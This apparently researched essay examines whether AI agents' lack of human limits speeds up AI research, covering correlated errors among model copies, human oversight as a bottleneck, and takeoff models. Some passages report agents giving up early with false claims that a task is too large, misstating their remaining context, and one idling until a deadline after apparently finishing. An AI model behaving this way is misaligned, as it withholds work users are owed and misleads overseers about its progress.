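Suppose the billing company asks several instances of a model to judge 100 doubtful records. Ten of the records use an odd date format that misleads every instance in the same way. On the other 90, each instance independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. A single instance gets 81 records right, on average. A majority vote among three gets about 87 right, since two instances rarely make a mistake on the same record. A majority vote among a thousand gets 90 right, and adding more instances cannot improve on that.

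Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6 independent votes. As N grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten. The formula describes how steady the vote is and does not directly give its accuracy. If shared errors never push the group below even odds of being right, the majority vote still converges on the truth as the group grows. On questions that mislead most of the group, the majority stays wrong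 however many members vote.

Measured correlations can be much higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones. Between two different models, the correlation was 0.591, which by the same formula makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

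*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on behalf of individual voters. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not detectably change the errors for the worst-served group.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. This could be partly because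 the questions that strong models still miss have one especially tempting wrong answer.

People share mistakes too, so a fair comparison needs human data. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Creative tasks have no wrong answers, so the experiment didn't measure shared mistakes, but it suggests that a group of different models offers less variety than a group of people.

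Varying the instructions doesn't necessarily help. *Model Capability Dominates* tried giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and concluded that this didn't work. Changing the voting rule can reduce the harm from shared errors when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used votes from 28 models. A company that would rather delay a correct invoice than pay a false one could require nine votes out of ten to approve payment, instead of a simple majority.

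*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much accuracy a group of models can lose when nobody can tell which answer is right. When models answered its questions incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the weaker models' votes counted equally. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, but a reliable way to check answers would have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

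Lean provides such a check for mathematics. If 999 agents fail to prove a statement and one succeeds, the team has a proof. So extra copies are most useful on checkable work, which is also where time horizons have grown fastest. Another copy is a poor substitute for a check. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

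### Can copies pool what they learn?

Agents can pool some of their experience by writing it down where others can find it, as the Fermat team did. But that team's 1,000 agents wrote about 2 billion tokens, enough to fill 2,000 context windows of a million tokens each. No agent could read more than a tiny part of the record, so most lessons would reach the others only through short notes.

Patel's essay discusses a more ambitious method, which he credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would learn from different jobs and bring the results back to a shared "hive mind" model, which would learn from all of them in batches. New agents would start with the combined experience. The proposal depends on agents that can learn on the job. Patel expected AI labs to release early versions of this ability in 2026, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

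Some experiments with neural networks make the pooling step plausible. In 2017, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained two copies of a small network on different samples of handwritten digits and averaged their weights:

merged weights = starting weights + average of the copies' changes

The merged network did better than either copy, provided that both had started from the same weights. Instances of one deployed model meet that condition. But averaging weakens what only a few copies have learned. If only one copy in a thousand has learned about the odd date format, plain averaging keeps a thousandth of the change it made. Adding the changes together keeps each at full strength, but they can interfere with each other. In 2023, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues reported that adding the changes from two specialised image models kept nearly all of both skills, while combining the changes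 from eight models lost more of their skills.

Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of others, which avoids averaging their weights. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used it to compress ten speech-recognition networks into one, which kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by using ten networks instead of one. However, all ten had learned from the same recordings, so the experiment didn't combine different experiences. To distil a billing agent's knowledge into the shared model, a developer would need examples that bring out what the agent had learned, and would have to avoid making the model worse at other tasks.

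Patel expects diminishing returns even if pooling works. The first thousand agents to work as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. If a situation arises in a fraction f of jobs and each of n agents does one job, the chance that at least one agent encounters it is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| How often the situation arises | Chance that 1,000 agents meet it | Chance that 1 million agents meet it |
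|---|---|---|
| 1 job in 100 | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 job in 10,000 | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 1 job in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |

Going from a thousand agents to a million mostly adds knowledge of rare situations. Patel doubts that these situations matter much in consulting. They could matter far more in aviation or medicine, where a one-in-a-million failure can kill people, so the returns from adding agents may diminish more slowly there.

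Another obstacle is that much of what an agent learns may be useful in only one place. Patel describes a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell, a judgment that depends on how that laboratory prepares its slides. Little of what an agent learned from doing this would help agents in other laboratories. The billing company's odd date format may likewise appear in no other database. The company also might not want a shared model to learn which of its customers dispute their invoices.

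### Work in a particular place

Copying a model doesn't produce more robots for it to control. Patel regards robotics as mainly a learning problem, because people with very little training can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely. If a model could learn as well as they do, a company could install it in every robot it owned and copy any skill one robot learned to the rest. But each robot could still do only one job in one place at a time, and a factory would have to build each additional one. To count the stock in twelve warehouses on the same morning, the billing company would need twelve people or twelve robots, even if it could run a million instances of the model.

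## Do models imitate human limits they do not have?

Models sometimes act as if they had a human limit that nothing in their design imposes. Some have stopped work early with much of the context window unused, and others have estimated that a job would take weeks when it took them minutes. Changing their instructions or training can remove much of this behaviour, so it is at least partly habit. It is harder to show that the habit came from human writing. When researchers ask models to forget things as people do, the models mostly fail.

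### How a habit could pass from text to a model

People wrote most of the text that a language model learns to predict, and when they are tired or short of time, they skip steps late in a long derivation or end a report by promising to cover the remaining cases later. A model that predicts such text well has to learn when people do this. If the billing agent's log already runs to hundreds of pages, "I'll leave the other records for a later session" may be a likely continuation, even if the agent could handle the next record as well as the first. This would be separate from the real decline in performance over long runs.

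A researcher can test for imitation by changing a model's instructions or training while keeping its architecture the same. If the limit disappears, the architecture was not imposing it. The limit may still not come from imitation, because developers train models further after they have learned from human text, and this later training could teach the same habit by penalising long answers. Testing the same model before and after the later training could help separate the two sources. A habit that appears only afterwards probably didn't come directly from human writing.

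### Stopping before the context runs out

In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. As fischerafael recounts in *The model that learned to worry*, the model rushed and took shortcuts near what it treated as the end of its context window. It also gave exact figures for its remaining tokens that were too low. Cognition fixed the rushing by enabling a window of a million tokens but capping use at 200,000. The model then worked normally with no more usable room than before, so a shortage of room can't have caused the rushing.

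Sonnet 4.5 also stopped early in Anthropic's own harness. Compaction wasn't enough to prevent this, so the harness cleared the context window completely and started a new agent with a handover file. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the early stopping disappeared when the company used Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, and that the resets had become "dead weight". These are developers' accounts of their own products and give no counts. Opus 4.5 may also differ from Sonnet 4.5 in more than its training.

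Cognition called the behaviour "context anxiety", which makes the model sound like a nervous worker. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, suggested that the behaviour arose because Anthropic had "trained claude code into sonnet". A model trained in a harness with a limited context window could learn to submit its work early without imitating people.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 4,095 for twelve. A panel of language models identified the failures in which a model gave up and claimed that the task was too big for it. These made up 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only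 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The figure was 11% for Sonnet 4.5, the model that had become famous for hurrying through software projects, so that behaviour may be different from giving up on a puzzle.

The puzzles fitted within the models' output limits, but giving up on the largest ones may still have been reasonable. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right has less than a 2% chance of making 4,095 correct moves in a row. The models that complained overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues think the overestimate leads models to quit. But they collected the estimates after each attempt, so it is unclear which came first.

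The training experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on reasoning that reached the right answer without any such complaint. They trained it only on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers.

| Disks | Complaint rate before | Complaint rate after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
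| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The complaints fell by about half with no change to the architecture, so many of them were habit. But with seven disks, the model still failed more than 90% of the time. Its claim that it couldn't solve most of these puzzles was correct, even if the reason it gave was wrong.

A second version of the model learned from all the correct solutions, including those with complaints, and its success rate with five disks fell to 46.7%. This hints that a model can pick up the habit from text that contains it, although here the text came from other models.

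Newer models also respond strongly to instructions. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let agents decide when to compact their own histories, but told them to consider it only once the window was 85% full. With a 128,000-token budget, Kimi K3 typically waited until 84% was in use, but first compacted at 29% without the instruction. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction, but did so at 16% without it. GPT-6.1 Sol was less sensitive to the instruction. Compacting early lowered some models' scores. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower when they managed their own histories than when the harness did.

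The timing is also a habit, since one sentence in the prompt can hardly change an architectural limit. Devoto and colleagues point out that Kimi K3's developers had penalised overly long runs in reinforcement learning. An agent that has learned to save tokens will look hurried even if it is not imitating humans.

Models may also stop at the wrong time because they can't accurately estimate how much of their context window they have used. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models to estimate the number of tokens in their input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, which would make it overestimate the space it had left. Cognition saw the opposite error in Sonnet 4.5. Putting a token count in the text improved the estimates, especially when the count was near the question. The count gives models information they lacked, so at least part of the problem isn't imitation.

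### Human-scale estimates of time

Coding agents often plan their work on a human schedule. In an example from Monperrus, Claude Code estimated that a new feature would take three to four weeks, then finished it in eleven minutes. Counting only working hours, that estimate was more than 600 times too long. Imitation is a natural explanation, because nearly all the project plans in older training text were for human teams. But the agent may instead have been estimating how long the feature would take a team of people.

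Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks. The typical estimate was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. The other two, small open models that had also learned from human text, typically guessed too low, so human text alone doesn't produce the overestimate. Garikaparthi argues that models misjudge the time because they don't observe how fast their hardware runs.

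Current agents' forecasts are much closer. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared forecasts with actual running times on 222 tasks. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual time, GPT-6 Astra's 1.4 times and Claude Fable 5.1's 1.3 times. The small size of these errors is better evidence against imitation than their direction. People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, but a model that copied even an optimistic human estimate would still greatly overestimate its own running time. In a preliminary study, Sol's estimates for a skilled professional were about three times as long as its estimates for itself, so it wasn't simply repeating a human figure.

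*AgentTime* also reports a pattern that resembles a human bias but has an unrelated cause. People tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told Fable 5.1 to work for a set time, it ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It mostly worked for as long as the task needed, and the requested time had little effect. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long. GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long, although in some runs it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

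### The winter break story

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had started giving short answers and leaving code unfinished. Some suggested the model had learned from human text that people slow down in December. The developer Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same request with a date in either May or December, and the December answers were about 5% shorter. Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, tried to reproduce the result and found no significant difference. In January 2024, OpenAI released an update that it said would reduce the "laziness", but the update didn't reveal the cause.

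This is the weakest case, since it rests on two informal tests that disagree. Their design was good, though, because it changed only the date. Repeating it on current models would take little effort. A convincing version would cover many kinds of task and every month of the year.

### Believable conclusions

People find it hard to judge an argument's logic separately from its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" sounds right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

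Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show similar effects. That same year, Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues compared people with Google's PaLM 2 models. The larger models reasoned more logically than the smaller ones, and more logically than people on average, but even the largest still made some human-like errors. Both studies used old models, so they can't show whether the effect persists in the leading models of late 2026.

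A model could show a content effect without copying human error. Even a model trained only on true sentences would give "roses are flowers" a high probability, and that could affect its judgment of the argument. People may make the same mistake for a similar reason, since believable conclusions are usually true. The effect might then count as shared under the earlier verdicts. A test could replace the familiar words with invented ones, or instruct the model to translate the argument into symbols before judging it. If its accuracy then rose to nearly 100%, the model would have had the logical ability all along.

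### Forgetting on request

If models had absorbed human limits from text, they should show those limits when told to behave like a person. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20, the longest list in the test. Telling the models to act as human participants did not change their digit spans. Reminding them that people have limited memory made only a few models perform more like people.

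Retelling a short story was the exception, since most models came closer to human performance when instructed to imitate people. One possible reason is that human writing contains many loose retellings of stories but few records of people failing to repeat digits. If so, models should imitate what people write when tired or hurried more readily than they imitate lapses that text doesn't record. This would fit agents that wrap up early but remember every digit. GPT-5.4 also became more human-like after seeing five people's results on the same task, but results from a different memory task helped little.

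Wang and colleagues had to impose a limit to get human-like scores more reliably. They made the model save what it had read as at most four short entries, then answer from those entries alone. Its digit spans came much closer to human ones, but its mistakes still differed from people's. It often left off the end of a list, which people rarely did. Models that had only the reminder tended to give a list of the right length with one or two wrong digits in the middle.

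Models were similarly unconvincing when they imitated schoolchildren. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken. The pupils in the comparison group answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. Six models told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

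These models had all been further trained to give correct and helpful answers, which may suppress an ability to imitate weaker readers. Stronger instructions were still unreliable. When Balog and Bakken told two models to act like a below-average pupil, the instruction had little effect on one of them.

Restricting the information worked better. Balog and Bakken had each model pick out up to four facts from the text, then took the text away before asking the questions. The gap between Llama 3.3 70B's average score and the pupils' shrank from 28 percentage points to 4. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well, so the improvement came from having less information, not from reading as a child does. The restricted model still found different questions hard from the pupils. Question difficulty correlated at 0.90 between two groups of real pupils, but at only 0.30 between the model and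 the pupils.

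## Do human limits still slow AI through the people who direct and check it?

People choose what AI agents work on, answer their questions, check their results and approve risky steps. Agents may have to wait for them, so human limits such as fatigue can slow the work even when the agents don't share those limits. The size of the slowdown depends on how much human time the work still takes, which companies' published figures mostly don't measure.

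Suppose the billing agent can work for eight hours before it needs an answer from its supervisor, who works from nine to five on weekdays. It starts at nine on Monday and stops at five, when she goes home, then waits until she answers at nine the next morning. If this repeats every weekday, the agent works 40 hours a week, the same as a person, though it could run for all 168. The company can put other agents on other jobs while this one waits, but that doesn't finish this job any sooner.

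### What people still do

The supervisor contributes to the billing job in several ways, and different changes would reduce the need for each.

| What she does | Example | What could reduce the need for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets goals | Decides whether to move disputed invoices at all | Letting agents choose priorities |
| Supplies missing knowledge | Explains one customer's odd date format | Records that agents can search |
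| Reviews output | Checks a sample of the converted records | Automatic tests and more reliable agents |
| Gives permission | Approves deletion of the old database | A rule that lets agents go ahead |

The person overseeing AI agents may need only ten seconds to approve a step, but the job may wait a whole weekend for her approval. Reviewing the agents' work takes more of her time as they produce more. The agents may also lack a fact that is quick to explain but that perhaps only one person in the company knows.

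In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set research priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that they can share, so the remaining parts limit the total gain. The same arithmetic applies to any job in which only some of the work gets faster. If the whole job takes one unit of time and agents do a share f of it n times as fast, that share now takes f/n. The rest still takes 1 − f, so the job speeds up by

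speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose the billing job takes a person 40 hours, including 4 hours of deciding and checking that only a person can do. Then f is 36/40, or 0.9. An agent that works 100 times as fast finishes the other 36 hours' work in about 22 minutes, so the whole job takes about 4.4 hours and is done about 9 times as fast. Even if the agent took no time, the job would still take the person's 4 hours, so the gain cannot exceed 10 times.

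| Share of the work that speeds up | Gain if agents are 10 times as fast | Gain if agents are 100 times as fast | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, agents and developers at Google together completed a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. By the formula, the work that didn't speed up took at most a sixth of the original time.

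The law gives the wrong limit if the human share of the work changes. If better tools halve the supervisor's four hours, the maximum gain rises from tenfold to twentyfold. If the agent's work is harder to check than a colleague's and she needs eight hours, the maximum falls to fivefold. The law also assumes a fixed amount of work. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. A laboratory with cheap agents might run a hundred experiments instead of ten, and learn more even if its researchers read only the most promising results.

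### Google DeepMind's figures

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development) in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. It also reported that AI is automating some parts of its research while humans remain involved.

According to the report, as covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (about 75%, by the article's account) rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer the work repeatedly or contribute to it.

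The 88% is a share of changes, not of the time people spent on them, so it can't be used directly in Amdahl's law. If people had to do 88% of the work at their old pace, agents could never speed up the whole by more than 14%. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that a change counted as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Only 11.9% met that standard. A change that needed three one-line instructions therefore falls in the same group as one that an engineer largely rewrote.

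Suppose 100 changes used to take an engineer five hours each, and 88 still need her. If she now spends 20 minutes on each of the 88, her total falls from 500 hours to about 29. If she spends four hours on each, it falls only to 352. Google DeepMind's 88% is compatible with either case. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, which would help distinguish the two cases.

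Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic in an interview with the Financial Times on November 29. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists designing networks, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging among the tasks that AI now helps with. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and said that humans would continue to oversee it.

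His statement doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI's contribution may have grown in the weeks between them. Or it may have been large all along without speeding up progress, if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the laboratory needs AI's help just to keep its earlier pace. The faster launch schedule, which Kavukcuoglu also attributed to self-improvement, is weak evidence of faster research. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but they were variants of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth.

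### More code and the same amount of finished work

PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science* reports that by May 2026 AI had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (accepted into its main version), and that engineers' output per quarter had risen eightfold. If output here means merged code, an engineer who used to merge 100 lines now merges 800, and up to 160 of those could still be hand-written. AI's share of the code therefore doesn't show how much of their old work engineers have stopped doing.

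Eight times as much code doesn't mean research moves eight times as fast, because AI research has many other potential bottlenecks. OpenAI gives this warning about its own counts of code and experiments. Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic's extra code has sped up its research, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

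Ordinary companies provide better evidence. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records of about 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same period at those that hadn't yet. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools.

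| Measure | Change after firms adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 30% more |
| Saved changes to code | 20% more |
| Batches of code submitted for review | 23% more |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change |

The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work. Chen and Stratton checked whether firms were finishing the same number of tasks but taking on bigger ones. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

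Much of the missing output seems to have been held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision. In Amdahl's terms, the human share of the total time grew as coding sped up. The data end before the strongest models of late 2026 were released, and those models may write code that needs fewer corrections. But a firm whose agents write better code could ask them for more of it, which would keep its reviewers just as busy.

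### The strain on supervisors

Reviewing mostly correct work for hours is much like the task given to Mackworth's volunteers, who missed more of the clock's jumps after the first half-hour. A person supervising several agents also loses time switching between jobs. If each agent needs ten minutes of attention an hour, one person working without a pause can supervise six. A thousand agents would need 167 supervisors at any moment, and about 700 to cover every hour of the week. The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had no researcher directing them, but Lean could check their proofs, and few other jobs have such a reliable check.

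Researchers at Boston Consulting Group studied the mental strain of working with AI among workers in the United States, and called it "AI brain fry" in Harvard Business Review. According to a summary by the design site Big Medium, participants described mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. Workers who had to watch their AI agents closely reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose agents needed little oversight. One engineering manager realised he had been "working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem".

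Workers reported a significant rise in productivity when they went from one AI tool to two and a smaller rise when they added a third, but productivity fell when they used more than three. These differences don't prove that supervision caused the strain, because people in demanding jobs may both use more tools and tire more. Workers who used AI to replace routine tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than those who didn't, although handing over unpleasant tasks could still leave them mentally tired.

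### A passing stage or a lasting one?

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a split among observers of AI companies. Some expect AI to automate AI research completely, which would make the human share of the work temporary. Others see today's agents as the latest in a long series of software tools, in which case people could keep doing part of the work indefinitely.

The speed of recent change favours the first view. At Google DeepMind, heavily AI-written code changes went from a minority of all changes to nearly all in five months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI can also help people with the checking. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave detailed logs and that software can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. Agents that take over routine work also free researchers for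 more oversight, though a company may prefer to use that time to build the next model.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons the need for human oversight could grow. Faster agents produce more experiments, code and decisions to review. If each new model is a bigger advance than the last, a mistaken decision to build or release one does more harm. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it.

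People may spend less time checking because agents make fewer mistakes, which is a real gain, or because a company under pressure lets more work through unchecked. Research speeds up just as much in the short run either way, so speed alone doesn't show which has happened. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies go back over past work to find out how many errors were missed.

People will probably spend less and less time supplying missing knowledge and reviewing checkable work, since searchable records and automatic tests can replace much of both. Judging which ideas deserve a large experiment is harder to hand over to AI. METR found that models were much weaker at tasks without clear answers, though they were improving. AI also makes ideas easier to generate, which leaves more of them to judge. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as a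 new bottleneck in science.

Permission differs from the other kinds of human work because more capable agents don't remove the need for it. People can require it for as long as they want someone to be responsible for the decision, and they may want this more as agents become more powerful. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed barring companies from using a breakthrough model to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days after training it. If agents had cut the development of a new model from 180 days to 18, the wait would raise the total to between 78 and 108 days, reducing a tenfold speedup to about twofold.

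## What follows for arguments about takeoff?

AI agents lack several of the limits that set the pace of human research, so they could speed up AI progress a great deal. The size of the speedup depends largely on whether research can go faster without more computing power for experiments, and published estimates disagree on this. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but Anthropic kept most of the key evidence from the public.

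### The argument from missing limits

Sotala's 2012 survey sets out the classic reasons to expect digital minds to outpace people. A mind that runs 10% faster than an equal rival gains more than a month every year. Raising an American child costs over $200,000 and takes about two decades, while copying a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. A digital mind that had mastered a skill could share it with others as a self-contained module, and one that didn't get bored or tired would have more time to work. If such minds designed faster computers and then ran on them, each generation of computers could take less time to develop than the last.

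Sotala also noted that the time needed to build the computers would eventually hold this process back. It could also stop if minds are hard to understand and modify, because several of the advantages depend on how easily anyone can do so.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms that an intellect far beyond ours could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

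The absence of some human limits most directly makes AI systems faster and more numerous, but a million copies of a mediocre researcher working day and night don't equal a brilliant one. Bostrom's answer was that any of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could in time develop the other two. Arguments for a fast takeoff need this step, because fast and numerous AI researchers have to discover how to build better ones.

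The evidence on today's agents supports some of the premises better than others:

| Premise | How it holds up |
|---|---|
| AI doesn't tire | Supported, though an agent's uncorrected errors build up over a long project |
| AI thinks faster | Supported for reading and writing, though long hidden reasoning uses up some of the gain |
| AI can keep more in mind | Altered: agents can see about a million tokens, but similar items interfere and summaries lose facts |
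| AI is easy to copy | Supported, though copies repeat one another's mistakes and need coordination |
| One copy can pass its skills to the rest | Weakened: copies share what training taught them, but developers have no proven way to merge what thousands of agents learn at work |
| AI can improve its own mind | Weakened so far: models that edited their weights mostly released abilities they already had |

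The weakness in the claim about shared skills changes the argument most. If nobody can write a new skill down, it reaches every copy only when the developer retrains the model, so the length of a training cycle helps set the pace of takeoff, however fast the agents think.

### More copies or faster ones

It matters a great deal whether AI adds researchers or makes each one faster. Suppose N agents work in parallel, each s times as fast as a human researcher of the same ability. Their combined research labour is

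labour = s × Nᵏ

The exponent k would be 1 if agents never interfered with one another. Economists call the loss from crowding "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical model of AI research, includes this loss because parallel researchers duplicate work, so doubling their effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

If k is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, then 10,000 copies working at human speed count as 100 researchers. They would count as about 16 if k were 0.3 and about 630 if it were 0.7. Coordination overhead and correlated errors lower k, and a reliable automatic check raises it.

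A researcher who thinks ten times as fast makes progress ten times as fast, because they take the same steps in the same order, with nobody to brief and no work to merge. Matching that with copies would take 100 of them at a k of 0.5. By the same reasoning, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips should be willing to give up as many as three-quarters of its agents to make the rest twice as fast, if the hardware allows such a trade.

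Freedom from fatigue works like extra speed. At a k of 0.5, the factor of 4.2 from working around the clock has the same effect as about 18 copies, if the work stays sound and the agent doesn't have to wait for people.

### When experiments need computing power

Thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run, and a laboratory's chips can run only so many experiments at once. Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a function called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, applies it to AI. With equal shares for the two inputs,

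pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour, K is the computing power available for research, and the pace is how fast AI software improves. All three start at 1. The exponent ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed

ceiling = (½)^(1/ρ)

The ceiling is 2², or 4 times the starting pace, if ρ is −0.5, and 2⁵, or 32 times, if ρ is −0.2. Without more chips, neither more AI researchers nor cleverer ones could push the pace past the ceiling.

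| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

If k is 0.5, a laboratory that gets 10,000 times as many researchers has 100 times the labour. Making them ten times faster as well brings that to 1,000 times. This extra speed raises the pace only from 3.3 to 3.8 if ρ is −0.5, but more than triples it if ρ is 0.

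Nobody has measured ρ well for AI research. Epoch AI has used −0.4 as an example, based on a 2014 estimate of how well labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing. Forethought reports that estimates for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The ceiling is about 6 if ρ is −0.4 and 32 if it is −0.2, and there is no ceiling if ρ is 0.

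Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research than in a factory. Economists' estimates describe what happens when firms add workers, not when workers become smarter or think faster. They also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands. Over longer periods, firms find ways to use whatever is abundant, so the measured bottleneck tends to weaken. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments.

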